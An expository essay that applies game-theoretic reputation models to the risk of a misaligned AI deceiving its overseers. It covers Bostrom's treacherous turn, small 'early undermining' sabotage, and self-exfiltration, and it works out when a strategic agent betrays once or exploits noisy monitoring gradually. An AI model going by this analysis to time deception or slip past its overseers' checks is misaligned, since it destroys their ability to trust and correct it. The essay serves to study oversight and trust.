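# Sudden betrayal and gradual exploitation of trust: reputation models and misaligned AI

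## Trust, hidden types and monitoring

Reputation models are a branch of game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice. They describe parties who interact repeatedly without knowing each other's motives. Economists developed them in the early 1980s to explain, among other things, why a chain store might fight every newcomer to its markets, and why two players might cooperate through most of a long match although each would gain in any single round by cheating. In both cases, a player can profit by acting tougher or kinder than it is because the other side is unsure what kind of player it faces. People who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence face a similar problem. An AI system may behave well because it has the goals its developers wanted, or because good behaviour serves other goals for now, and people may be unable to tell which from its behaviour alone.

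A misaligned AI system, whose goals differ from those its developers intended, might write and review code inside the company that built it, knowing that people check its work. It could work flawlessly for as long as necessary, then do one thing that puts it beyond correction, such as copying itself to machines outside the company's control. Or it could misbehave in small ways all along, leaving a weakness in one program and slightly distorting a test result in another. In *Scheming AIs*, a study of AIs that perform well in training in order to gain power later, Carlsmith (2023) calls small sabotage that prepares for a later takeover "early undermining", and leaves open how much of it such an AI would risk. Getting caught would give people an example to study and use to warn others, so an AI of roughly human ability might avoid all misbehaviour until it was extremely confident of escaping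 notice.

Reputation models can support a forecast of either sudden betrayal or gradual exploitation, depending largely on how accurately observers can see the agent's behaviour. A long run of good conduct followed by one late betrayal is more likely when observation is exact, while repeated cheating as trust declines is more likely when observation is noisy.

### The trust game

A small game shows the difference. In each period, an observer decides whether to trust an agent. If the observer declines, both get 0. If the observer trusts, the agent either honours the trust, which gives each of them 1, or betrays it, which gives the agent 2 and costs the observer 1. *Trust and Betrayals* (Pei, 2020) studies a game of this form with a seller as the agent. Once a client has agreed to buy, the seller gains by skimping wherever the client will have trouble checking.

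How confident must the observer be? Write h for the probability that the agent will honour, b for the observer's gain if it does and c for the observer's loss if it does not. Trusting then pays h × b − (1 − h) × c on average, which is zero or better when

h ≥ c / (b + c).

With gain and loss both equal to 1, the observer trusts whenever the probability of honour is at least one half. The equal stakes are a simplification. An observer who would lose nine times as much from betrayal as they would gain from honoured trust should trust only when that probability is at least 0.9.

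If the two meet only once, and the observer knows that the agent cares only about its own payoff, the observer stays away. It foresees that the agent would betray its trust, since betrayal gives the agent 2 and honouring trust gives it 1. Each therefore gets 0, when each could have had 1. The agent would gladly commit to honouring trust if it could, but it chooses only after the observer has trusted it, when it does better by betraying.

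Repetition and a visible record can get people out of this trap, at least for a while. In *Repetition and Reputation* (Bohnet and Huck, 2004), 312 people played a version for small sums. A player who declined to trust kept 50 cents, one whose trust was honoured got 80, and one whose trust was exploited got 30, so trusting brought an average gain only if partners honoured it more than two times in five. The partner earned 40 cents by honouring trust and 90 by exploiting it. Over the first ten rounds, partners who received trust honoured it 30 per cent of the time among strangers with no access to each other's records, and 55 per cent of the time when the trusting player could see the partner's record. The experimenters then removed the records for ten more rounds, and honouring in that group fell to 18 per cent, the same level as among people who had never had records. Much of the earlier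 honouring was evidently meant for future partners to see. Some of what remained may have come from people who prefer to honour trust even when no future partner will learn of it.

### Types and reputation

Game theorists put that difference between people into the model as a difference of type. An agent's type is its lasting, privately known character, such as its goals, which others must infer from what it does. Two types are enough here. The commitment type always behaves in one fixed way whatever the incentives, and in this game it always honours. The strategic type honours only while doing so serves its own aims. (Economists usually call this one the "normal" type, without evident irony.)

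The agent's reputation is the probability that observers assign to its being the commitment type. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, distinguish this from a looser usage, in which players have a "reputation" for cooperating because each expects retaliation for cheating. In that usage, players have no doubt about each other's types, so they have nothing to learn from past conduct. When types are hidden, past conduct is evidence of an agent's type, and the agent has a motive to build the belief that it is trustworthy, to maintain it, or to milk it by cheating repeatedly at a level that loses only a little trust each time.

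Reputation and the chance of honour are different quantities, and confusing them causes trouble later. If p is the reputation and s is the probability that a strategic agent would honour this time, then

h = p + (1 − p) × s.

An observer who is sure that a strategic agent would betray (s = 0) trusts an agent only if its reputation is at least 0.5. But a reputation of 0.2 is enough if the observer thinks a strategic agent would honour trust with a probability of at least 0.375, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5. People may therefore place a good deal of trust in a watched agent even if they think it is probably faking.

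The commitment type is the part of the set-up most open to objection, since few real agents ignore incentives. Mailath and Samuelson reply that the same agent can be described as having ordinary preferences but being rewarded only for honouring trust. Camerer and Weigelt created such a type in the laboratory in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*. Their subjects played a lending game eight times, and with a small, controlled probability the borrower's payoffs made repaying the better choice. Pei drops the commitment type altogether. Every seller in that model gains by cheating, and sellers differ only in how much they gain.

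The discount factor δ is the weight an agent puts on the next period's payoff relative to this period's. It lies between 0 and 1, and is close to 1 for a patient agent. Suppose that one betrayal would end all trust for good. Honouring trust for ever is then worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ), while betraying at once is worth 2. Honouring is much better for the agent at δ = 0.9, where it is worth 10, but betraying is better at δ = 0.4, where honouring is worth only about 1.7. This comparison assumes that the observer will notice a betrayal.

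### What the observer sees

Under perfect monitoring, observers see each action the agent takes. Under imperfect monitoring, they see only a noisy signal that both good and bad actions can produce. *Reputation Effects* (Mailath, 2007) gives the example of a restaurant whose customers never see how hard the kitchen works and judge it by the meal. Effort makes a good meal more likely but doesn't guarantee one, and a kitchen that makes little effort sometimes produces a good meal too.

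Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what this does to a reputation:

new p = p × (chance of the evidence from a commitment type) / [p × (chance of the evidence from a commitment type) + (1 − p) × (chance of the evidence from a strategic type)].

Suppose the reputation starts at 0.8 and the observer expects a strategic agent to betray this time. If monitoring is perfect and the observer sees a betrayal, the reputation falls to 0, because a commitment type never betrays. Now suppose the observer sees only results, which turn out well 80 per cent of the time after honour and 60 per cent of the time after betrayal. A bad result has a probability of 0.2 if the agent is a commitment type and 0.4 if it is strategic. After a bad result, the new reputation is (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4), or about 0.67.

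| Monitoring | What the observer sees | Chance if honoured | Chance if betrayed | Reputation before | Reputation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Betrayal | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Perfect | Honour | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Imperfect | Bad result | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Imperfect | Good result | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

A betrayal that would destroy the agent's reputation under perfect monitoring leaves it well above the one-half cutoff when monitoring is noisy, even if the result is bad. Six times in ten the result is good, and the agent's reputation rises. On average, a betrayal lowers the reputation from 0.80 to about 0.77. If the observer continues to expect a strategic agent to betray, each bad result halves the odds that the agent is trustworthy. The observer stops trusting the agent after three bad results in a row, which lower the odds from 4:1 to 1:2.

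How much an observer learns from an agent's conduct depends on the observer's expectations as well as the evidence. Suppose the observer expects a strategic agent to honour trust at this stage, just as a committed agent would. Under perfect monitoring, good conduct is then certain from both types, so it doesn't change the agent's reputation. A reputation of 0.8 would stay at 0.8 through a hundred such rounds, although a betrayal would still prove that the agent was strategic. Mailath works through an equilibrium of this kind, in which the commitment type and the normal type behave alike and the customers' belief stops changing after the first period. With noisy signals, an observer with the same expectation attributes even bad results to luck, so the agent has little reason to keep honouring trust.

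*Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) places two conditions on the noise in monitoring. Every signal must be possible after every action, so that no single observation is proof. The signals must also differ enough in frequency that an observer could identify any fixed behaviour from a long enough record. Some real checks do not meet both conditions. An auditor who opens one file in ten and recognises any forgery on sight will usually find nothing, but a single find is proof.

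How much an observer learns from a betrayal depends both on how accurately they can monitor the agent and on whether a trustworthy agent could have done the same thing. In Pei's game, buyers see every past outcome without error, yet sellers still exploit their reputations. Even the most trustworthy seller sometimes exerts low effort, so one instance of it proves nothing about a seller's type, and a worse seller can cheat and then rebuild its reputation. If the trustworthy type is the simple commitment type, which always honours trust, a single betrayal under perfect monitoring proves that the agent is not that type, so it can betray only once before it is exposed. Better monitoring alone can't provide that certainty when trustworthy agents also make mistakes.

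### The treacherous turn

When the model is applied to AI, the agent is the AI system and the observer represents its overseers, meaning the developers, operators and users who decide how much to rely on it. The model fits AI imperfectly in some respects, since developers can copy or retrain a system, which customers cannot do to a firm.

The AI idea closest to the perfect-monitoring case is the treacherous turn, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in *Superintelligence* (2014). In this scenario, an AI cooperates while it is weak, and does so more as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, it strikes without warning or provocation and begins to reshape the world to suit its final goals. Danaher's *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* quotes a passage in which Bostrom has the AI reveal its unfriendly nature only "when it no longer matters whether we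 find out".

Danaher considers how the treacherous turn affects an obvious safety proposal, which is to test an AI at length in a closed environment and release it once it has behaved well often enough. If an AI might be planning such a turn, testers cannot infer that it is benevolent from the fact that it seems so. Danaher worries that, by this reasoning, there may be no amount of good behaviour that counts as reassurance. Bayes' rule makes this worry more precise. Good conduct in a test raises an AI's reputation only to the extent that the testers think a strategic AI would have behaved worse. If they are certain it would have behaved just as well, the result does not change the AI's reputation. If they think it would have slipped in some fraction of the tests, through impatience or because it failed to recognise a test as one, each clean result raises the AI's reputation by more the larger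 that fraction is.

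## One final betrayal when every action is seen

Three papers from 1982 explain why a calculating agent might behave perfectly for a long time and then betray once, and roughly when to expect the betrayal. In all three, everyone sees every action and knows in advance how many encounters there will be. The papers address why a firm would fight a price war that loses money, but the argument applies directly to the trust game.

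### Why trust unravels when types are known

Suppose an agent and a series of observers will play the trust game a hundred times, and the observers know that the agent is strategic. In the hundredth encounter, the agent would betray any trust it was given because there are no later encounters to consider, so the observer declines to trust it. In the ninety-ninth, behaving well could benefit the agent only by winning trust in the hundredth, which it will not get whatever it does. It would therefore betray in the ninety-ninth too, and that observer also declines. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies all the way back to the first encounter. Both sides end up with nothing, whereas each would have received 100 if the observers had always trusted the agent and it had always honoured that trust.

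The economist Reinhard Selten had found the same result in what he called the chain-store paradox. A chain store faces one possible competitor in each of many towns, and a price war in any town costs it more than sharing the market. Backward induction implies that the store never fights, although intuition suggests that it should fight the early entrants to frighten off the later ones. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out a strange consequence: even if the store had somehow fought every entrant so far, the next one would still expect it not to fight, because no past conduct can shake the entrant's certainty about what the store will do.

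They trace the paradox to the assumption that everyone is certain of the store's motives, certain that everyone else is, and so on without end. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, relax this assumption by allowing a small probability that the store enjoys fighting. Milgrom and Roberts instead allow a small probability that the store follows a simple rule, such as always fighting. In a third paper, the four economists apply the idea to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by defecting, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A slight chance that one player follows the rule "cooperate first, then copy the other's last move" can sustain cooperation until the last few rounds.

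### How much reputation is enough

In the trust game, the small doubt is a small probability that the agent is the commitment type. Let n be the number of encounters left, including the current one, and p the agent's reputation. The argument again starts from the last encounter.

With one encounter left, a strategic agent betrays if trusted. The chance that the agent honours trust is therefore p, and the observer trusts if p is at least 1/2.

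With two encounters left, a strategic agent can betray now for a payoff of 2, after which no one will trust it. Or it can honour trust now for 1 and hope to betray for 2 in the last encounter. If its reputation is already above 1/2, the last observer will trust it, so it honours now and gets 3 in total instead of 2.

If p is below 1/2, strategic agents can neither always honour nor always betray. If they always honoured, an honoured encounter would leave the reputation unchanged, below 1/2, and the last observer would decline, so a strategic agent would do better to betray now. If they always betrayed, a single honoured encounter would prove an agent trustworthy, so a strategic agent would do better to honour. In the only stable outcome, strategic agents betray with a probability between 0 and 1 such that an honoured encounter raises the reputation to exactly 1/2. By Bayes' rule, the reputation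 after honour is p/h, where h is the overall chance of honour, as before. Setting p/h = 1/2 gives h = 2p. The current observer trusts if h is at least 1/2, so a reputation of 1/4 is now enough.

Each further encounter halves the requirement again. With n left, an honoured encounter must lift the reputation to the level that the next observer requires, (1/2)^(n−1). So h = p × 2^(n−1), and the observer trusts if

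p ≥ (1/2)^n.

If p is at least (1/2)^(n−1), the agent already has the reputation that the next observer requires, and a strategic agent honours with certainty.

An agent with a 1 per cent chance of being the commitment type needs a reputation of at least (1/2)^7, about 0.8 per cent, to be trusted with seven encounters left, and (1/2)^6, about 1.6 per cent, with six left. It therefore honours with certainty while eight or more encounters remain. With seven left, its reputation is enough for the current observer but not for the next, and it may betray. The total chance of honour across both types is then 0.01 × 64 = 0.64. Since the commitment type always honours, a strategic agent honours with probability (0.64 − 0.01)/0.99, or about 0.636, and betrays about 36 per cent of the time.

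| Encounters left | Reputation if the agent has always honoured | Chance that the observer trusts | Chance that a strategic agent betrays if trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 0.010 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.010 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 0.016 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.5 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.5 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

From six encounters left onward, an agent that has survived sits exactly on the threshold, so the observer is indifferent between trusting and declining. The observer must trust half the time, so that honouring now, worth 1 plus an even chance of 2 next time, equals the 2 from betraying at once. If the observer declines, no new evidence arrives but the requirement doubles for the next encounter, so no one trusts the agent again. Multiplying through the table shows that a strategic agent betrays someone in about 58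 per cent of plays, nearly always with seven or six encounters left. In the rest, the observers withdraw before it acts. It almost never gets as far as betraying in the last encounter, where one might have expected it to.

However long the game is, only the last seven encounters are unsafe. The first three of ten are safe, as are the first 993 of a thousand. In a game of a hundred, the strategic agent collects 1 in each of the first 93 encounters and can then take 2 by betraying, for a total of 95. Its reputation stays at 1 per cent throughout those 93 encounters, and the observers are still right to trust it.

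### Checking the result against the chain store

Kreps and Wilson's formulas give the same figures. Their entrants stay out if the chance of a fight is at least b, so b does the work that one half does here, and an entrant with n stages left stays out when the store's reputation for toughness exceeds b^n. The chance that a weak store fights an entrant in the closing phase is

(1 − b^(n−1)) × p / [(1 − p) × b^(n−1)].

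With b = 1/2, n = 7 and p = 0.01, this comes to 0.636, so there is a 36 per cent chance that the store gives way.

The two games differ in when the first test comes. A chain store with a good enough reputation meets no challenger, so it has no occasion to show weakness. In Kreps and Wilson's example, with b = 1/2 and a prior of one in ten, the first entrant appears with three stages left, although the store might already have given in with four left if anyone had challenged it. In the trust game, the agent has a chance to betray whenever it is trusted, so with the same numbers the first betrayal could come with four left.

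The closing phase lengthens slowly as the initial doubt shrinks. Kreps and Wilson note that even if entrants see only one chance in a thousand that the store likes fighting, they stay out while more than ten stages remain. For one chance in a million, the corresponding number in the trust game is twenty. The observer's stakes affect the length more. If an observer needs a 0.9 chance that trust will be honoured, the threshold is 0.9^n, and with a prior of 1 per cent the first possible betrayal comes with 44 encounters left instead of seven. Betrayal at that point is also much less likely, with a probability of about 7 per cent.

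All these calculations depend on the number of encounters, however long they take. Kreps and Wilson consider the same game played more and more often for proportionately smaller stakes, and find that entrants then stay out until the very last instant. Seven encounters take nearly two years if people review an agent's work every quarter, and seven minutes if they review it every minute. A forecast that betrayal will come "late" therefore gives little idea of the date unless we know how often the agent has a chance to betray.

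### What the doubt has to be about

Kreps and Wilson themselves raise the main objection to the theory. A tiny probability of an unusual type completely changes the outcome of a long game, and they suspect that an analyst could obtain almost any outcome by choosing the type cleverly. Game theory has no rule for which types to include. In the trust game, the long stretch of good behaviour therefore depends on observers allowing some chance that the agent *always* honours trust. If they suspected instead that it might honour trust ten times and then stop, those ten encounters would do little for its reputation.

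Observers must also interpret actions in the natural way, so that fighting never makes a store look weaker and honouring trust never makes an agent look worse. Without this requirement, Kreps and Wilson can construct an equilibrium in which a tough store does not fight, because entrants would take a fight as a sign of weakness. They set this equilibrium aside as implausible, and once they impose the requirement, essentially one pattern of play remains. The requirement is easy to accept in the trust game, although a very suspicious overseer might distrust an agent that behaves conspicuously well.

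The theory requires less uncertainty about the store than it seems to. Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with the observation that a weak store may fight even if every entrant knows it is weak. As long as each entrant is unsure whether the others know, the store still has a reputation to keep up among them. Similarly, an agent could go on behaving well for years after each of its overseers has privately concluded that it is strategic, as long as none of them is confident that the rest agree.

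### Saving a lie for when it matters

So far, every encounter has had the same stakes, so the agent's only reason to prefer one to another was its distance from the end. Real opportunities vary. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies how someone whose motives are uncertain becomes credible through reliable behaviour, and when that credibility is worth exploiting. The agent can be thought of as an adviser who is either a friend or an enemy posing as one. The enemy gains when the listener acts on false information. But a friend never lies, and the listener finds out afterwards whether the advice was true, so a single lie ends the enemy's credibility. Until it lies, the enemy has to give accurate and useful advice, which helps the listener it hopes to harm.

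German counter-intelligence faced this problem in the Second World War after capturing radio operators of the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network. It kept the transmissions running and let some accurate reports through so that Moscow would still trust the channel when a false report could do serious damage.

In the trust game, uneven stakes can make the betrayal come earlier. Suppose there are twenty encounters and an agent has a reputation of 0.6, high enough for observers to trust it even if they expect a strategic agent to betray. With equal stakes, a strategic agent honours nineteen times and betrays in the twentieth encounter. If all the payoffs in the fifth encounter are multiplied by w, betraying there gets the agent 2w instead of w, a gain of w. But it loses all its later payoffs, which are 1 from each of the next fourteen encounters and 2 from the last, or 16 in total. The agent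 therefore betrays in the fifth encounter if w is above 16. If the fifteenth encounter had the larger stakes instead, w would only need to be above 6, because the agent would have fewer later payoffs to lose.

Observers who see the large opportunity coming can do something about it. If the agent's reputation were 1 per cent and w were, say, 50, they would expect a strategic agent to take the bait, and they would decline that one encounter. Its refusal reveals nothing about the agent, so they could go back to trusting it with ordinary stakes afterwards. Likewise, a listener who follows Sobel's logic should be most sceptical of advice at the moment when a lie would be worth most, however good the adviser's record. An enemy does best, then, when it can recognise the valuable moment and the listener can't. (In these examples the stakes vary by chance. An agent that gains larger opportunities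 *because* people trust it has a further reason to wait.)

### What people do in the laboratory

In Camerer and Weigelt's lending game, described earlier, a borrower who prefers to cheat should repay in the early periods and default more and more often towards the eighth. After many repetitions of the whole game, subjects played roughly that way, but borrowers repaid more often and for longer than predicted. Camerer and Weigelt could explain this if lenders held a "homemade" prior, privately adding 0.17 to the small probability, built into the experiment, that a borrower would prefer to repay. This is reasonable, since some people honour trust even when no one will ever hear of it. A reputation of 0.17 in the even-stakes trust game would keep a strategic agent honest until only three encounters remained.

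In a later test, *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, Ochs and Neral (1992) got much the same results as Camerer and Weigelt when they used the same payoffs. But when they changed the borrowers' payoffs, behaviour shifted systematically in a direction the theory did not predict, and homemade priors could not explain the shift. The size of the homemade prior also differed between the two experiments. One reason for the theory's poor fit may be that, in the closing phase of the trust game, it derives how often observers trust from the agent's payoffs and how often the agent betrays from the observers' payoffs, whereas people are more likely to respond to their own incentives. The laboratory evidence supports the general pattern of good behaviour early and cheating late much better than it supports the exact probabilities.

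The largest body of evidence on how cheating changes with experience comes from the prisoner's dilemma, where both players can betray. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) had students at New York University play 20 or 30 matches each, with a new random partner each time. Matches lasted either four or eight rounds, and players knew which. In each round, players earned 51 points each if both cooperated and 39 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 63 points and the cooperator 22 in the "easy" version, compared with 87 and 5 in the "difficult" version.

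To compare the four conditions, they considered a player choosing between always defecting and conditional cooperation, which means cooperating until someone defects. Their measure was the probability the player must put on meeting a conditional cooperator for the two strategies to be equally good. They chose the payoffs so that this probability would be the same in the easy four-round match and the difficult eight-round one.

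| Condition | Belief needed to cooperate | Cooperation in the first round, matches 1–15 and 16–30 | Cooperation in the last round, matches 1–15 and 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29%, then 20% | 4%, then 3% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49%, then 57% | 8%, then 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49%, then 45% | 10%, then 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80%, then 88% | 9%, then 3% |

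With experience, students in the easy eight-round condition became more cooperative at the start of a match and less so at the end. They were learning to cooperate until a chosen round, or until the partner defected if that came first, and then defect for good. Such plans fitted 57 per cent of play in the first match and 89 per cent in the last. Embrey and colleagues found the same drift in the five earlier experiments whose data they reanalysed.

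But in the easy eight-round matches where cooperation lasted past the first round, the most common round for it to break down moved about one round earlier for every ten matches played. A player who expects the partner to defect in round seven wants to defect in round six, and so on backwards, so the old unravelling argument did apply, but the process was slow. When Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student and simulated a thousand matches, cooperation in the easy eight-round condition gradually disappeared from the later rounds but survived in the early ones. In the other three conditions, first-round cooperation soon fell below 10 per cent.

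This only partly fits the 1982 models. Their observers start with the right probabilities and have nothing to learn from one match to the next, whereas the students clearly revised their expectations about other people. Removing the most cooperative students from the simulations sped up the unravelling only slightly, so belief in unusually trustworthy partners cannot fully explain why cooperation lasted. No student cooperated unconditionally, since even the most cooperative one defected at least 34 times.

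### What makes the betrayal sharp

The prediction of one late betrayal depends on a known last encounter. Without one, backward induction has no starting point, and a patient strategic agent may honour trust indefinitely. Milgrom and Roberts show that a firm facing an endless series of entrants can sustain its threat even when entrants are certain of its type, but also that many other patterns of play become possible, so the theory no longer predicts a single one. In the worked example, observers protect themselves by growing wary once six encounters remain. If only the agent knew which encounter was the last, observers could not time their caution, and the agent could delay its betrayal until much closer to the end.

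The prediction also depends on every action being observed exactly and on trustworthy agents never slipping. Under these conditions, a single betrayal destroys all trust permanently, which is why the agent holds back for so long. Kreps and Wilson concede that they "loaded the deck" by studying such a fragile reputation, and they suggest that reputation is powerful partly *because* it is fragile. An agent that would lose all trust after even a small betrayal has no reason to keep the betrayal small. If it would lose only a little trust, it could betray, wait and betray again, and keeping a long clean record would no longer be its best plan.

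## Gradual exploitation when actions are seen only through noise

In Sobel's model, the listener finds out afterwards whether the adviser told the truth, so an enemy posing as a friend can lie only once. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, change one assumption by giving even honest advisers unreliable information. Their advisers are insiders and market gurus who can profit by moving prices with distorted announcements. Because a wrong forecast is not necessarily a lie, the public has trouble learning which announcements are honest, and an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out".

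Suppose an honest adviser's forecasts come true 90 per cent of the time. An opportunist has equally good information but reverses one forecast in ten, so its forecasts come true 82 per cent of the time. If listeners know that opportunists do this and the adviser's reputation is 0.8, a failed forecast lowers it to 0.69 and a successful one raises it to about 0.81. On average, the opportunist loses less than one percentage point of reputation per forecast.

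Cripps and colleagues note that an adviser in this model eventually reveals its type in every equilibrium where behaviour depends only on the current reputation. An opportunistic adviser's reputation approaches zero but never reaches it, because an honest adviser with very bad luck could have produced the same record. Benabou and Laroque conclude that where honesty is hard to verify, restrictions on insiders' trading may be needed to protect the information in prices. They apparently do not expect the slow loss of reputation to be enough of a deterrent.

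### Why the reputation cannot last

Cripps and colleagues prove that the same decline happens in a wide class of games. In their leading example, which Mailath and Samuelson present as a story about a firm, the firm faces a series of customers who each buy once. The firm chooses high or low effort while the customer chooses a high-priced or low-priced product, and neither sees the other's choice first.

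| | Customer buys the high-priced product | Customer buys the low-priced product |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | Firm 2, customer 3 | Firm 0, customer 2 |
| Low effort | Firm 3, customer 0 | Firm 1, customer 1 |

The customer does better with the high-priced product if the chance of high effort is at least one half, the same cutoff as in the trust game. The firm earns 1 more from low effort, whatever the customer buys. So in a single encounter the firm chooses low effort, the customer buys the cheaper product, and each gets 1. A firm that could commit to high effort would get 2.

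Customers see only whether the result is good or bad. High effort produces a good result with probability p, and low effort with a smaller probability q. The game meets the two conditions on monitoring introduced earlier as long as neither probability is 0 or 1. With more than two levels of effort, customers may be unable to infer the firm's behaviour from long-run frequencies. Suppose good results followed careful work 90 per cent of the time, average work 85 per cent and careless work 80 per cent. An agent that always did average work would produce good results as often as one that chose between careful and careless work at random with equal probability, so customers could not distinguish the two however many results they saw.

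The result also requires that the commitment type's behaviour give customers a single best reply, and that a strategic firm do better by departing from that behaviour when customers reply this way. Constant high effort meets both conditions. The first fails if the commitment type exerts high effort exactly half the time, because customers are then indifferent between the products, and a strategic firm may be able to imitate that type for ever.

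Under these assumptions, if the firm is in fact strategic, its reputation tends to zero with probability one. This holds in every Nash equilibrium, meaning every outcome in which each side does as well as it can given what the other does. It also holds for any discount factor below 1, so even a very patient firm eventually loses its reputation.

In equilibrium, the firm must cheat at least some of the time. If customers expected even a strategic firm to behave perfectly, they would put every bad result down to luck, and the firm would have no reason to make the effort. Because customers expect some cheating, they can learn about the firm's type from its results.

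The full proof also has to rule out cheating that dwindles fast enough for the firm to keep some reputation permanently. Customers cannot expect their opinion of the firm to move in a particular direction, since they would then revise it at once. A quantity with this property is called a martingale, and a martingale that stays between 0 and 1 must eventually settle down. The customers' opinion cannot settle at 1 if the firm is strategic. For example, if the odds start even and customers are right about how strategic firms behave, the chance that a strategic firm *ever* reaches odds of 99 to 1 in its favour is at most one in 99.

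Suppose the reputation settles somewhere in between. Customers must then have stopped learning from the results, so they must expect a strategic firm to act just as a committed one would. They buy the high-priced product and will keep buying it almost regardless of the results. The firm sees the same results, so it can work out that customers will stay, and it gains by making less effort. This contradicts what the customers expect, so the reputation can settle only at zero.

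A single lapse becomes very cheap as beliefs settle. Take a firm with a reputation of 0.8, good results 90 per cent of the time after high effort and 80 per cent after low effort, and customers who expect a strategic firm to slack one time in a hundred. A bad result lowers the reputation from 0.800 to 0.798. Slacking adds only ten percentage points to the chance of a bad result, so it costs the firm about a fiftieth of a percentage point of reputation on average. If the firm slacks whenever the price is this low, however, the lapses accumulate in its record and eventually give it away. (The argument requires the firm to discount the future at least slightly. Otherwise even a tiny change in belief might matter, by affecting behaviour in the very distant future.)

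Under perfect monitoring, the penalty for a lapse need never shrink, unless the commitment type itself sometimes lapses. Cripps and colleagues note that if the commitment type works hard with probability three-quarters, the theorem applies even though customers see every action.

A firm that loses its reputation can still keep some trust. If high effort produces good results 90 per cent of the time and low effort does so 30 per cent of the time, a patient firm can earn up to 1.83 per period even when everyone knows it is strategic. In one such arrangement, the firm works hard half the time, and customers buy the high-priced product more readily after a good result. If low effort instead produces good results 80 per cent of the time, results depend too little on effort to support any such arrangement, and the firm's payoff is 1, the same as if no one had ever trusted it. How much people can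 safely rely on a known opportunist therefore depends on how well they can check its work.

In the product game, customers keep buying something, so evidence keeps arriving. In the trust game, an observer who declines to trust learns nothing further, so the reputation would freeze at its current level instead of sinking to zero, although the observer has already withdrawn by then.

*Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) extends the theorem to a long-lived observer whose opinion the agent cannot see. For example, the observer may be a company that interprets market prices in light of its own output, which outsiders do not know. The agent then has trouble telling when a lapse would do it little harm. Its reputation still fades, because an observer who has formed a firm opinion acts on it, and the agent can eventually infer that opinion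 from the results.

They also prove that each such game has some date T after which the reputation is negligible in all equilibria, with a probability as close to one as desired. The same is true of games with a known last period, if they are long enough. In the previous section, by contrast, an agent whose every action was visible could keep its reputation intact through the first 993 of a thousand encounters. With noise and a fixed discount factor, lengthening the game beyond a certain point does not postpone the loss.

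### What a patient agent gains first

An older theorem seems to imply the opposite. Fudenberg and Levine (1992), in *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed*, studied the same kind of game and found that a sufficiently patient strategic agent earns nearly as much as it would if it could publicly commit to a strategy. In the product game, such a firm earns nearly 2 per period in every equilibrium, even if customers start out almost sure that it is strategic.

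The firm can secure this payoff because it can always imitate the commitment type. *Stochastic Control Approach to Reputation Games* (Dalkıran and Yüksel, 2016) illustrates this in a version where later customers learn how hard the firm worked. A customer who buys the cheaper product must think the chance of high effort is at most one half. If the firm then works hard, its reputation at least doubles. After this happens six times, a reputation that started at 1 per cent is at least 64 per cent, and customers buy the high-priced product.

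When results are noisy, each surprise is smaller, so the firm needs more of them. *Simple bounds on the value of a reputation* (Gossner, 2011) derives explicit limits using relative entropy, a measure of how badly someone predicts. If results occur with probabilities P but an observer predicts probabilities Q, the relative entropy is the average of the natural logarithm of P/Q, weighted by P. It is zero when the predictions are right and grows as they get worse.

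Let μ be the firm's initial reputation, and suppose that it always works hard. The observers' prediction errors, added up over all periods, then come to at most ln(1/μ) on average, because the observers gave the truth at least a weight of μ from the beginning. For μ = 1 per cent, the total is about 4.6. Write d for the smallest error a customer can make while still preferring the cheaper product. Customers can then prefer it in at most 4.6/d periods on average. The resulting guarantee, as an average payoff per period, is

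2 × [1 − (1 − δ) × ln(1/μ) / d].

The table applies the formula to an initial reputation of 1 per cent. The firm can always get 1 by never making an effort, so the table shows 1 wherever the formula gives less.

| Good results after high and low effort | d | Most periods of distrust, on average | Guarantee at δ = 0.99 | At δ = 0.999 | At δ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% (perfect monitoring) | 0.693 | 6.6 | 1.87 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
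| 67% and 33% | 0.057 | 81 | 1 | 1.84 | 1.98 |
| 90% and 80% | 0.011 | 423 | 1 | 1.15 | 1.92 |

Noise therefore makes a good reputation slower to build and to lose. When results are weak evidence of effort, only a very patient firm can count on profiting from a good reputation.

These profits are compatible with the eventual loss of the reputation, because Fudenberg and Levine measure the firm's payoff from the start. A firm with a discount factor of 0.999 places less than 1 per cent of its total weight on payoffs after period 5,000, so it can earn close to the full value of a good reputation and still have no reputation by period 10,000. In the last row of the table, the guarantee for such a firm is worth more than 1 only while its reputation exceeds about 0.4 per cent. The reputation eventually drops below that level for good, and the guarantee is then no longer worth more than 1. Fudenberg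 and Levine hold the initial reputation fixed and consider increasingly patient firms, whereas Cripps and colleagues hold patience fixed and consider what happens as time passes.

Mailath and Samuelson give several reasons to care about late periods, even though the firm gives them little weight. An analyst may come across a relationship without knowing how old it is, and a planner responsible for all the customers has to count the late ones too. The early periods are comparatively safe. Cripps and colleagues observe that if the firm is patient enough, every equilibrium of the product game begins with a long stretch of nearly constant high effort and high-priced purchases, despite the noise.

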